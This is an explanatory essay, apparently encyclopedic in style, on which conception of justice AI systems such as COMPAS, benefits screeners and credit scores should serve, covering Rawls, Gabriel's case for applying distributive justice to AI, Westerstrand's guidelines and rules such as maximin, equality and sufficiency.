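# Which conception of justice AI systems should serve

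## The question and the main kinds of justice

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets welfare payments, public housing, loans, insurance or bail, and job sites use them to choose which openings each visitor sees. Codes of AI ethics routinely call for such systems to be fair or just. Sixth-century Roman lawyers defined justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* treats this as the most plausible core definition, but the definition does not specify what each person is due, which could be an equal share, a share in proportion to need, a proper hearing, or respect. Anyone who wants a just AI system therefore has to say which kind of justice they mean, and somebody must have the authority to choose.

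The choice of conception changes what an engineer would build. American judges deciding whether to lock someone up consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) worked out how a system for the same decisions might look under six conceptions of justice. If a just distribution is whatever a free market produces, the system would put a price on liberty and process the payment, much as the US bail system already does. If goods should go by need, it would assess what detention interrupts, such as a job, a tenancy or a single parent's care for a child. If liberty is an equal right that the state may remove only through a process the person can contest, even an accurate forecast is unacceptable, because people can't dispute a calculation about their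 future the way they can dispute an accusation about their past, so there may be nothing to build. A communitarian would take the standards from the community concerned. A designer who starts from the claims of marginalised groups would have those groups help decide what the system measures and whether to use it at all. Forecasting reoffending is central to the design only for a utilitarian, who holds that the just arrangement is the one with the most total wellbeing.

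Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka consider the real COMPAS closest to the utilitarian version. The fit is loose, since the scores estimate the harm of releasing people but not the harm of holding them. The tool could have come close to utilitarianism without anyone choosing it. They warn that when nobody states what justice means, some conception applies by default.

Who decides which conception of justice an AI system serves depends on the system. For a benefits model, the legislature that wrote the eligibility rules, the agency that bought the software and the vendor that chose what it predicts each make part of the decision. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, much of the decision is made during alignment, the work of making an AI system act on intended goals, values or principles. Developers commonly do this by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. Neuman (2026),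 in *Justice After Identity*, asks whose ratings count and who writes the principles that some developers add. Neuman argues that a model that has learned to win raters' approval conforms to that procedure, but not necessarily to justice. Adding more raters would not solve this problem, because most of a population can support a discriminatory policy.

### Fairness, justice and the institution around the model

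People who write about AI often use "fair" and "just" interchangeably, though the words tend to mean different things. In technical work, "fair" usually refers to a group fairness measure, a statistic that compares a model's decisions or errors across social groups. One such measure is calibration. Suppose a model gives each of 100 men and 100 women a 70 percent chance of qualifying for a benefit. If about 70 of the men and about 70 of the women do qualify, that score means the same thing for both groups. A model is calibrated if this holds at every score.

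Vredenburgh (2022), in *Fairness*, accepts that calibration captures part of fairness, which is treating like cases alike. But a model may predict accurately by relying on social patterns that keep a group disadvantaged, so a model that is fairer in this sense can leave a society less just. Vredenburgh would put the other values of justice first under unjust conditions, and holds that fairness has no value without just background institutions. We can accept that fairness trades off against those other values without accepting that it has no value in an unjust society. Even in a very unjust society, an applicant has a complaint against a clerk who enforces a deadline on her and waives it for her neighbour.

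Other authors use "fair" to describe how people reach a decision. Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, start from fairness as nonarbitrariness, roughly the demand that a procedure not favour anyone without good reason. "Just" is usually broader and covers what people can claim from one another and from their institutions. This includes whether a benefit should exist and how much money the state puts into it, and statistics about a screening model have no bearing on either question.

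Nobody can judge a model apart from the institution that uses it. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, holds that the moral properties of algorithms are "not internal to the models themselves" and come from the social systems that deploy them. For example, two agencies might use the same model, with the same accuracy, to predict which benefit claims contain mistakes. One sends a caseworker to help the flagged applicants correct their forms. The other stops their payments until an investigator has time to review their claims, which may leave a family without rent money for months. Arguments about bias also depend on the institution. As Neuman points out, a distribution is biased only relative to some standard, and the right standard depends on what the institution is for.

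It also follows that a complaint of injustice should be addressed to people. *Justice, injustice, and artificial intelligence* describes the use of AI as a new way of harnessing human power rather than taking it out of human hands. The model still matters. If it misreads one group's records far more often than everyone else's, few agencies could justly use it for anything important.

### One benefit, three kinds of justice

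Picture a city that can pay a housing benefit to 1,000 households, has 4,000 applications, and uses a model to screen them.

Distributive justice concerns how institutions share out benefits, burdens and opportunities. It involves someone who distributes, several people with claims, and a criterion such as equality, desert or need. If the criterion is need, a city acts unjustly when the model it uses to allocate money excludes the poorest households and selects better-off ones.

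Procedural justice is the part concerned with how institutions make decisions, whatever the outcome. The city fails here if it rejects an applicant on the strength of a wrong income record and gives her no chance to see or correct it. (Corrective justice, a wrongdoer's duty to make good a loss, is a separate kind.)

Recognition means treating and regarding someone as a person of equal standing, and philosophers call its denial misrecognition. The city misrecognises a married same-sex couple if its system will register them only as unrelated adults. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) distinguish two things people seek as recognition, respect and esteem. Everyone has an equal claim to respect, simply as a human being. Esteem is positive regard for what is distinctive about a person or group. The couple want respect, and it is much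 less clear whether a benefits office owes anybody esteem.

One decision can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the model ranks households accurately by need and the 1,000 poorest get the money, but the other 3,000 receive a one-line refusal with no reasons and no appeal. The distribution is right by the criterion of need, but the procedure is poor. Now suppose the city publishes its rule, explains each refusal and hears appeals promptly, but the rule ranks applicants by years of unbroken employment. The procedure is good, but the people with the least may well come last. Someone who thinks benefits should reward work would call that distribution just, so judging a distribution requires choosing a criterion first. The same-sex couple might receive the full amount on time, with a full right of appeal, and still live in a city that does not count them as married.

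The tests also overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a procedure can be unjust because it makes people disclose information that they find humiliating to reveal, and a theorist of recognition would object to the same procedure. Meeting one test can also use money needed to meet another. A city with a fixed budget pays for each appeals officer with funds that could have housed someone.

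### Rawls and the critics of distribution

Much of the modern argument about distributive justice builds on or disputes the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1971) asked which principles free and rational people would choose for the basic structure of their society, meaning the major institutions that together assign rights and divide the gains of social cooperation. They choose in an imaginary situation called the original position, behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they don't know their own class, talents, intelligence or idea of a good life, but they do know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences. Rawls reasoned that whatever they agree on is fair, because nobody can tilt the principles toward their own case. He therefore called his theory "justice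 as fairness", though he did not mean that justice and fairness are the same concept.

Rawls thought that they would choose two principles. In the later wording quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the first guarantees each person the same "fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", such as freedom of conscience, the vote and the protection of the rule of law. The second permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions. They must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people of similar ability and motivation have similar prospects, whatever their birth. They must also work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which is known as the difference principle. The liberties take priority over the whole second principle, so a government may not, for instance, exempt college students from a military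 draft on the ground that educated civilians raise output. Within the second principle, fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. As an example of the difference principle, imagine one economy where the poorest group averages an income of 30,000 and the richest 150,000, and another where the poorest average 20,000 and the richest 500,000. The first is preferable under the difference principle, both to the second and to an economy where everyone gets 10,000.

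The veil alone does not produce these principles. Neuman cites the economist John Harsanyi's result that a chooser who has an equal chance of being anybody, and who maximises expected utility, ends up a utilitarian. That objection disputes only the theory's conclusion. From the 1990s several philosophers also disputed its subject, arguing that such theories reduce justice to the question of who has what. Iris Marion Young argued that respect and esteem are relationships and social processes, which nobody can divide and hand out like income. Axel Honneth went further and traced economic injustice itself to a failure to recognise the worth of people's contributions. Nancy Fraser argues in *Social justice in the age of identity politics* that justice requires both redistribution and recognition.

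Defenders of distribution can reply that Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes, and that he wrote that the effects of inequality on status "can be serious evils". Both sides care about people's standing, but they disagree about whether it can be described in terms of shares.

### The missing framework

Some scholars, including Le Bui and Noble (2020) in *We're Missing a Moral Framework of Justice in Artificial Intelligence*, thought that AI ethics had largely skipped this argument. Le Bui and Noble doubted that the fairness and bias remedies then attracting investment could solve the problems that had prompted them. They argued that data are never neutral or objective, so no one can certify them as unbiased. They wanted the field to examine the power structures that concentrate capital among elites.

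Gabriel opened his 2022 essay with Le Bui and Noble's complaint and drew on Rawls to answer it, arguing that principles of distributive justice apply to many AI systems. This answers the complaint only partly at best, because Le Bui and Noble worry about power at least as much as about how goods are distributed. Gabriel acknowledges that the concerns also involve racial justice, criminal justice, historic injustice and the disciplinary power of institutions.

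A framework also has to serve people who will never agree on how to live. *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, treats this disagreement as central to AI governance. The framework must be definite enough for someone to build or audit a system with it, too. Five questions help show how far each conception of justice meets these requirements.

- What facts does it need? To apply the difference principle, an agency has to forecast how the worst-off would fare under each available design. For a procedural test, the case file may be enough.
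- How does it reach a verdict? Sometimes by comparing outcomes, as with the imaginary economies. Fraser's standard works differently: Engelmann and Susser stress that no decision procedure yields a definite answer, and that people have to argue it out in public.
- What design does it favour? With COMPAS the answers ran from a marketplace for liberty to no system at all.
- How would anyone measure it? Analysts can count payments and error rates. Whether a system demeans people is a qualitative question, which is one reason Engelmann and Susser give for the thinner research on it.
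- Where does it break down? The data may not exist, or two requirements of the same theory may collide. Gabriel expects a possible clash of this kind within Rawls's own principles, between treating individuals consistently and securing similar outcomes for groups.

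## Gabriel's case that distributive justice applies to AI

Gabriel argues that Rawls's principles of justice apply to many AI systems, although Rawls wrote them for constitutions, property law and markets. Rawls mentioned technology only three times in *A Theory of Justice*, and the people in his original position choose principles without knowing what level of technology their society has reached. If Gabriel is right, a bank that uses a model to score borrowers, or an agency that uses one to screen benefit claims, must do much more for the worst-off than avoid discrimination.

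Gabriel first has to show that it makes sense to judge technology by standards of justice. Political philosophers had mostly treated technology as outside their subject. On one prominent reading of Marx, technology drives history and shapes people's moral beliefs, which leaves little room to judge it independently. Gabriel answers that people make choices about technology. Engineers pick designs, firms pick products and governments write rules, and others can ask whether those choices are just.

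### The argument step by step

Set out as numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Principles of distributive justice apply to the basic structure of society. Outside it, people are relatively free to pursue their own aims.
2. The basic structure is a composite of sociotechnical systems, meaning systems that people and technology make up together.
3. AI increasingly shapes parts of that structure, including courts, welfare agencies, lending and the job market.
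4. A practice falls under distributive principles if society needs it to maintain background justice, or if it has a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances.
5. Many AI systems now meet both of these grounds.
6. Distributive principles therefore apply to the design, development and deployment of those systems.

In the second step, Gabriel argues that institutions and the technology they use can together produce effects that neither would produce alone. He cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who describes a feedback loop in American welfare offices. The offices collect more data about marginalised people when they claim benefits, and officials then use the data to single out the same people for suspicion and extra scrutiny.

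These six steps show that some principles of distributive justice apply, but not which ones. A utilitarian could accept all six and then ask for whichever system produces the most wellbeing. Gabriel's specific demands come from Rawls's two principles, so they also need the case for those principles to succeed. Gabriel nonetheless writes that in these contexts the proper goal of alignment "is not an open question", which seems too confident given how many people reject Rawls. (Gabriel's papers of 2020 and 2025 turn to how people who disagree might choose principles by a fair process.)

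### Background justice and a credit score

Background justice consists of the surrounding conditions that keep dealings between individuals fair over time. Rawls developed the idea in reply to the libertarian Robert Nozick, who held that if people start from a just position and deal fairly with one another, whatever results is just. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, explains Rawls's argument that many fair deals can together deprive some people of the means to bargain, "even though nobody acts unfairly". Rules for individual traders can't prevent this, because the effects are too distant and indirect for a trader to foresee. Society therefore needs institutions, such as a tax system, that keep correcting the distribution.

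Credit scoring shows how AI can affect distribution. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that labeling someone a credit risk and charging them more makes them more likely to default, whereas an engineer who studies a bridge doesn't change it. Suppose two people with the same income each borrow 10,000 over five years. The model rates one of them safe, and he pays 8 percent interest, or about 203 a month. The other missed some payments while she was ill, so she pays 24 percent, or about 288 a month. The extra 85 makes her more likely to miss another payment, which would lower her score again. A landlord or insurer who checks the score may then turn her away.

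The lender priced the risk honestly and the borrower agreed to the terms. But if loans like this are made across a whole population for years, people who began with slightly worse luck may end up having to accept whatever terms they can get. Rawls wanted the basic structure to prevent that. Gabriel argues that scoring systems now help determine how a person's past choices affect their future options, so they can counteract this process or speed it up. How much they speed it up is an empirical question, and Gabriel relies on Pasquale's observation rather than a measurement of how many defaults the higher prices cause.

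It is easier to show that AI systems have profound effects. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Rashida Richardson, who lists decisions they now help make, including whose food subsidies the state ends and how much healthcare benefit a person gets.

### Four demands on the systems

Gabriel draws four demands from Rawls. The first is publicity, which means that citizens must be able to know and accept the grounds on which their major institutions work. Anyone who deploys AI in such an institution must therefore offer a public rationale. This rationale can't rest on a company's profits or its founder's convictions, because people with other goals have no reason to accept them. Developers and deployers must also test the system before deployment and explain its performance in non-technical language, so that outsiders can debate it. An opaque hiring or credit algorithm is hard to reconcile with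 this demand even if its decisions are good. Gabriel treats calls for explanation as part of the entitlement to publicity, though what a rejected applicant can claim in her own case is mainly a matter of procedural justice.

The basic liberties include the rule of law, which requires officials to administer rules impartially. Gabriel cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who interprets this as ruling out public institutions where officials' racial bias frequently distorts enforcement. Gabriel sees no reason to hold a biased program to a lower standard than a biased official. Its errors might even seem worse, since such programs could do better than people. The list of liberties can also grow, since Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it without knowing a society's social, economic and technological circumstances. Gabriel thinks it may now need to include a right to privacy, to protect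 people from invasive surveillance and behavioural manipulation.

Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity concerns people's actual prospects, so Gabriel wants tools such as job sites to help correct bias in society as well as bias in their models. Suppose a job site removes sex from its recommendation model but still shows engineering vacancies mostly to men, because men have clicked on more of them in the past. This would satisfy a purely formal view of equal treatment, but not Rawls's principle. American lawyers similarly disagree about whether discrimination law should only stop decision-makers from treating people differently because of race or sex, or should end the inferior status of whole groups. Gabriel finds the second aim closer to Rawls. He leaves the question of what a substantively fair outcome would look like for a particular tool to further research and public discussion.

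Under the difference principle, a technology that leaves the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms fails, however efficient it is. Gabriel also asks for the worst-off to be as well off as any alternative design would make them. Suppose the poorest applicants to a loan scheme now score 100 on some measure of benefit, and the lender could equally well build a model that raises this to 105 or one that raises it to 110. Choosing the 105 model would help the poorest but still fail the test. Whether anyone can apply this test to a single system is a difficult question.

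### Why redistribution afterwards is not enough

One could argue that the tax system already handles distribution. Companies could build whatever works best, and the government could tax the gains and give the money to the poor. Rawls gave taxation and fiscal policy as examples of areas where the difference principle applies.

Gabriel accepts that justice requires redistribution but thinks it comes too late for some purposes. Designers can prevent some inequality that nobody can prevent later. For example, a team building a benefits model can decide before launch that a missed letter won't count as evidence of fraud. If the model instead flags someone who is then evicted, a tax credit two years later won't undo the eviction. Gabriel's other reason concerns self-respect, since money doesn't restore the standing of someone the state has treated as a suspect.

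Gabriel's argument from self-respect is the more convincing one. Where only income is at stake, compensating people later might sometimes leave the poorest with more than building a more equal system would, and Gabriel doesn't compare the costs of the two.

### Search, recommendation and "duties of deployment"

Gabriel also considers AI that doesn't help run a court, a welfare office or a bank, such as search engines and recommendation systems. Many of these systems probably have profound effects, because search influences what people believe, and recommendations can shape people's desires and character even as the system learns to satisfy those desires. Gabriel is less sure that they bear on background justice, and calls the attempt to extend distributive principles to them "somewhat inconclusive".

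Given that hesitation, Gabriel seems to want both grounds, or at least to doubt that profound effects are enough on their own. If they were, the principles would already cover search engines.

Even if these systems are outside the basic structure, justice still constrains them. Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but he thought a just society must organise the media so that citizens' political liberties keep their fair value. Gabriel holds by analogy that any public deployment of AI must at least be compatible with just institutions. Rawls's theory also gives individuals a duty to support institutions that enable fair cooperation. Gabriel extends this duty to groups that create new technologies, which have "duties of deployment" to support such institutions and not subvert them. A company would presumably breach these duties if it knowingly let its recommendation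 system spread false polling dates.

Gabriel also suggests that the demand for public justification may reach well beyond the basic structure. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that when a technology affects people enough, they have a right to be consulted and to influence decisions about it. Without that right, private actors would control too much of everyone's future. Such a right could leave less room for private experiment, but Gabriel replies that people are freer when someone regulates the practices that could interfere with their freedom. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that less public oversight always means more liberty, but it leaves open how large a product must become before the public has a right to influence its developer's decisions.

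### Do private companies belong to the basic structure?

Rawls never settled which institutions make up the basic structure. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, describes two camps. On the coercive account, only institutions with legal power to coerce people belong. On the profound-effects account, an institution belongs if it affects people's lives deeply enough. (Abizadeh finds a third reading, close to Rawls's official definition, which picks out the institutions that set the basic terms of social cooperation.)

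On the coercive account, part of Gabriel's conclusion still holds. Courts and welfare agencies enforce their decisions by law, so the principles would govern how they use risk scores and eligibility models, including models they buy from private vendors. The principles would not govern a private lender's scores or a job site's rankings. Lawmakers would have to regulate lenders and job sites justly, but the companies would have no duty to maximise the prospects of the worst-off. Singer (2015), in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, argues that the corporation is not part of the basic structure, but considers it a weakness of Rawls's theory that it can't be applied to corporations.

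So Gabriel needs something like the profound-effects account to cover private companies, but that account has a well-known problem, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen raised in *Where the Action Is*. Rawls said that the basic structure comes first because its effects are so profound. Cohen argued that if Rawls counts only legally coercive institutions, his boundary is arbitrary, because a family that expects women to do most of the housework also affects life chances profoundly, even though no law requires it. If Rawls counts everything with profound effects, justice also applies to family habits and to the pay that talented people hold out for. Cohen welcomed that result, but it is awkward for Gabriel, because a test that covers credit scores would also cover a great deal of ordinary private behaviour. Requiring a link to background justice as well would narrow the test somewhat.

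Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, makes the fullest case for including technology companies in the basic structure. Rawls sometimes included the family, and families can't legislate, so an institution doesn't need legal power to belong. Social media companies also have coercive power, since they can delete people's posts or ban them from places where much public debate happens. Private firms may also define the standards that public institutions apply. When ProPublica reported that COMPAS overestimated Black defendants' risk of reoffending, its developer replied that it had used a different measure of fairness. The courts and defendants had no part in choosing that measure. Westerstrand adds that regulation has not been enough, partly because companies lobby the people who write it and partly because harms often become clear only after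 deployment.

The point about families is a good objection to the coercive account. The evidence on regulation is weaker support because it shows that legislators have failed to control these companies. Someone who shares Singer's view could accept that and ask for better laws.

Another difficulty is that Rawls himself said, in a passage Abizadeh quotes, that the difference principle does not apply to "particular transactions or distributions, nor to the decisions of individuals and associations". One bank's refusal of one loan looks like such a decision. But a score that most of a country's lenders consult works more like a rule of the economy than a single transaction. Rawls also exempted individuals because they can't foresee the remote effects of their dealings, and a company with repayment records on millions of people can foresee much more than a single trader can. This seems the best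 argument for including some private systems. It depends on a system's reach, so it would cover a national credit bureau but not a small lender's spreadsheet.

Perhaps the argument depends too much on where the boundary of the basic structure lies. Berkey (2020), in *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics*, rejects the view that principles of justice bind corporations only if they are part of the basic structure. On Berkey's view, we should be concerned with how corporate behaviour affects people's economic and social conditions. Westerstrand objects that this takes Rawls's theory further than Rawls would have accepted. That is probably true, but it matters only to people who want to stay faithful to Rawls.

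### Westerstrand's guidelines

Westerstrand's 2024 paper turns Rawls's principles into guidelines for organisations. It covers every public or private organisation that provides or deploys AI, on the grounds that they profoundly affect people's lives, limit people's ability to act as free and equal, and help secure just background conditions. These grounds don't support so wide a scope, because a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot does none of these things.

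The guidelines keep Rawls's order of priority.

- An AI system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties. These cover freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties, the integrity of the person and the rule of law.
- It must not damage people's opportunities to seek income and wealth. An organisation that uses AI in recruitment, performance evaluation or access to education must use unbiased training data or correct for the bias, explain the grounds of each outcome, and prevent feedback loops that repeat biased results. If it can't, it should not use AI for the purpose.
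- Any inequality that AI affects must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

Because liberty comes first in the ordering, Westerstrand rules out mass surveillance even where it would benefit the least advantaged. But she admits that the ordering doesn't settle conflicts among the liberties themselves. For example, continuous surveillance might protect people's physical integrity by preventing assaults while reducing their freedom of thought.

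Westerstrand thinks the conditions on recruitment are close to impossible to meet with the datasets now in use, so in practice the guideline is close to a ban. She argues that human recruiters' bias doesn't justify a lower standard for AI, and that AI systems tend to make bias against particular groups systematic. But if an employer has a biased recruiter and a somewhat less biased model, forbidding the model leaves applicants with the more biased option. An absolute threshold for AI alone can produce a worse result than comparing the available options, as the difference principle does.

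Westerstrand's lending example shows what the last guideline adds. Suppose a bank's model for predicting default respects the basic liberties and the bank has dealt with its biases. Westerstrand holds that the model still fails the difference principle if it mainly benefits shareholders and does nothing for the least advantaged. The second fault is the decisive one, because shareholders could take most of the gains from a just lending model as long as no alternative would leave the poor better off.

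Westerstrand also acknowledges that the guidelines lack metrics and worked applications, and that it may be impossible to estimate precisely how a system affects the least advantaged. Another limit Westerstrand acknowledges is that the guidelines assume a liberal democracy, while many of the companies concerned operate under several governments, some of them undemocratic.

### Can an algorithm be fair at all?

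Some critics think Rawls's theory can't properly be applied to an algorithm. Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, published by the Prindle Institute, starts from Rawls's focus on the basic structure of society and his view of citizens as free and equal. Free people can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and they can make valid claims in their own right. Schultz argues that an algorithm can't treat anyone this way, because it doesn't think and because treating someone as predictable is incompatible with treating them as free. Suppose a court denies bail because a program puts the chance of flight at 75 percent. Schultz questions whether the program treats the defendant as free just because its output is a probability.

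The objection that AI doesn't think would also exempt tax schedules, and Rawls certainly meant his principles to govern taxation. He asks whether free and equal citizens could accept an institution's rules, and that question makes sense whether a clerk or a computer applies them. The objection about prediction is harder to answer. But even without software, a judge can guess which defendants will flee, so the objection counts against detaining people on predictions in general.

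Schultz is more persuasive on the common remedy of keeping a human in the loop. An official whose only reason for a decision is the program's output adds nothing, but the decision may be fair in Rawls's sense if the official has independent reasons that treat the person as free.

Because Rawls restricts justice to institutions, his theory lets us call the court or the credit system just or unjust, but not the model that is one part of it. This is no problem for Gabriel, who places the moral properties of algorithms in the social systems around them from the start. It is a bigger problem for researchers who write Rawls's principles directly into a model. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, calls it "too big a jump" to go from principles for a constitution to constraints on one algorithm's outputs. Silva also points out that Rawls's "worst off" are the people with the least income or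 wealth, whereas some of these researchers apply the difference principle to groups defined by race or gender. Improving a model for the racial group it serves worst may well be a good idea, but it isn't an application of the difference principle. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, makes the related complaint that predictive policing can wrong a specific community, and that it is unclear how we would identify that wrong using principles designed for a whole society's institutions.

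Silva goes further and claims that Rawls's theory would not judge a racist AI output impermissible in itself. This seems too strong for public institutions, given Shelby's reading of the rule of law. It is more plausible for one of Silva's examples, a Google photo app that labelled African Americans as gorillas, because the app enforced no law and allocated no money. Gabriel would probably have to appeal to the social bases of self-respect to bring the app under distributive justice.

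### Assistants with a billion users

Gabriel's essay appeared in spring 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, according to CTV News. The company now reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges in its research that multiple accounts and devices can lead to double counting, so the number of distinct people is probably lower. Even if it were much lower, it would still be in the hundreds of millions. Do assistants used on this scale meet Gabriel's two grounds?

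User numbers are evidence that an assistant is pervasive, but not that its effects are profound. A billion people asking for recipes would not raise a question of distributive justice. But people increasingly use assistants to find out about the world, which is the use Gabriel had in mind when discussing search. OpenAI said in 2026 that search use in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. If a large share of the public now gets its information this way, the profound-effects ground is probably met, at least for the population as a whole. It is much less clear whether a given user's life chances depend on the assistant. She can usually switch to another one or do without, unlike a benefits claimant, who can't choose which model screens her claim.

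The case on background justice is weaker. A widely used assistant might compound inequality if people who pay for a stronger model write better job applications and appeal more parking fines, and those advantages could add up as loan terms do. Usage figures alone can't show that this is happening on a scale that threatens anyone's equal standing.

Gabriel's argument does apply when an institution builds the same model into its decisions, for example when a lender uses it to assess borrowers or an employer uses it to sort applicants. These uses fall under the argument just as credit scoring does. CTV News quotes OpenAI as saying that its models reach more than two million businesses. Each deployment has to be assessed separately, because the same model could fall under distributive principles when a bank uses it but not when a customer uses it at home.

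Winner's demand for consultation applies whenever a technology's impact is large enough, and a consumer assistant with this many users is a strong candidate. Some developers have consulted members of the public about how their models should behave. Westerstrand objects that the company still decides who takes part, whether to act on what they say and whether to ask them again.

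## Distributive rules and the designs they select

Someone who accepts Gabriel's argument must still decide which distributive principle a system should follow. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) divides any such principle into a measure and a rule. The measure, which philosophers also call the currency of justice, is the kind of benefit or burden to distribute, and the rule is how to distribute it. "Equal incomes" has income as its measure and equality as its rule, and people can object to either part while accepting the other.

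### What people share

Rawls judges how well off people are by their primary goods, which are things that are useful whatever a person wants from life, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Utilitarians use welfare, meaning pleasure, happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed resources. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to bid for things that suit their plans, and can first buy insurance against having been born disabled or with few talents. The economist Amartya Sen proposed capabilities, which are people's real opportunities to do and be things they value, such as getting to work or reading a web page.

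Welfare may be closest to what ultimately matters to people, but it is hard to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, some critics think nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, even in theory. A simple total of satisfied preferences would also count a majority's wish that a minority have less. Income is much easier to measure, but Sen complained that measures of resources leave out "what these good things do to human beings". Two people on the same income aren't equally well off if one has to spend a third of it on managing a disability.

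Lundgard shows how the choice of currency changes who counts as badly served by a product. Suppose a job site sends timed online tests to promising candidates, and sends extra tests to disabled people to make up for past discrimination. If the currency is tests received, blind candidates are doing well. But many such tests don't work with screen readers, the software that turns a page into speech or braille, so they may be the worst-served group on the site if the currency is the capability to complete a test. Changing the rule for distributing tests wouldn't help them, because they would only get more tests they can't use.

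Lundgard's other case is less conclusive. Researchers had trained a text-prediction model to be as accurate as possible for whichever group it served worse, speakers of African-American English or speakers of Standard American English. Lundgard points out that speakers of African-American English might welcome better predictions, since phones often mark their words as misspelled, or might find it insulting for a phone to imitate them. The researchers had tested the model on anonymous online workers without asking whether any of them spoke the dialect. So nobody knew whether accuracy was the right currency, and Lundgard had no evidence that it was the wrong one.

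The currency also limits the choice of rule. Any rule about the worst-off requires a clear ranking of who is worst off, and a capability measure with several indicators may not provide one. Lundgard suggests that the people affected should choose the relevant capabilities and indicators. Developers would then combine the indicators, for instance by averaging scores from 0 to 1, and redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, which they would later raise. Averaging seems risky because a blind candidate who cannot complete the test (0) but can contact a recruiter (1) would get 0.5, which hides the problem with the test. Lundgard allows teams to keep the indicators separate, but then they may be unable to rank who is worst off.

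### Four designs for a training programme

We can see what the rules do by setting those doubts aside and using income as the currency. Suppose an employment agency has a model that assigns 100 jobseekers to training courses, and its engineers can build four versions. The table gives the yearly incomes, in thousands, that people would have afterwards.

| Design | 60 people | 30 people | 10 people | Total |
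|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 22 | 10 | 2,860 |
| B | 32 | 23 | 14 | 2,750 |
| C | 31 | 21 | 16 | 2,650 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1,500 |

In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the incomes of the individual jobseekers.

The **greatest total** rule selects the design with the largest x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, which is A. The best argument for this rule is that it counts everyone's gains equally, so an extra thousand matters as much whoever receives it. Rawls objected that it ignores the separateness of persons. Someone might sensibly accept a hard year for a better life overall, but the ten people who end up with 10 under A get nothing back for their sacrifice.

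Researchers sometimes choose this rule for technical reasons. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) studies how to allocate help while protecting the privacy of people's data, and adopts the total because privacy methods handle sums well. The paper acknowledges that the total is the same when half the people have 1 and half have 0 as when everyone has 0.5. Technical convenience is a reasonable basis for starting a research programme, but an agency couldn't offer it to the bottom ten as a reason for choosing A.

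**Maximin.** Maximin selects the design with the largest min(x₁, …, xₙ), which is C, where the lowest income is 16. Rawls's difference principle applies the same idea to the institutions of a whole society. The argument for maximin is that under any other design, somebody would end up with less than the poorest people have under C. The main objection is that it ignores how much everyone else loses. Compared with B, design C gives the bottom ten people 20 more in total and the other ninety 120 less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a starker example. Everyone in a large group has a serious chronic illness, and one of them, who is slightly worse off, also gets headaches. Maximin requires using a pill to stop his headaches from getting slightly worse, even if the pill could instead cure everyone else.

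Maximin is also sensitive to outliers. If one person will have no income whatever the agency does, all four designs score zero. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi therefore suggest in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) using the average position of the worst-off 5 percent. Other work on machine learning, such as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), applies maximin to the expected position of the worst-off group. Using group averages makes no difference in this example because everyone within a group has the same income, but in a real programme an average could hide a group's poorest members.

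**Strict equality** requires xᵢ = xⱼ for every pair of people, and only D satisfies it. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) explain the case for it in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*. If people are moral equals, anyone who wants a larger share has to justify it with reasons that everyone could accept, and until someone does, only equal shares are legitimate. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) made the underlying idea more explicit as the Principle of Equality, which holds that it is "in itself bad" if some people are worse off than others.

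Parfit also gave the best-known objection, which he called levelling down. Every group has more under C than under D, so anyone who prefers D wants to make all 100 people poorer. Most egalitarians would reply that D is better in one respect and worse overall, but then they need another rule to choose among A, B and C. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) warns of the same problem in software, where adjusting a model to satisfy a fairness measure can lower the welfare of every group.

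**Sufficiency** requires xᵢ ≥ t for everyone, where t is the line that marks having enough. If t is 13, B, C and D all pass, and the agency picks B if it breaks ties by total income. Hertweck and colleagues give a strong argument for this rule. In their example, ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. Equal shares of four would kill everyone, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. If the currency is food, maximin does no better than equality, because four units is the most the worst-off person can get.

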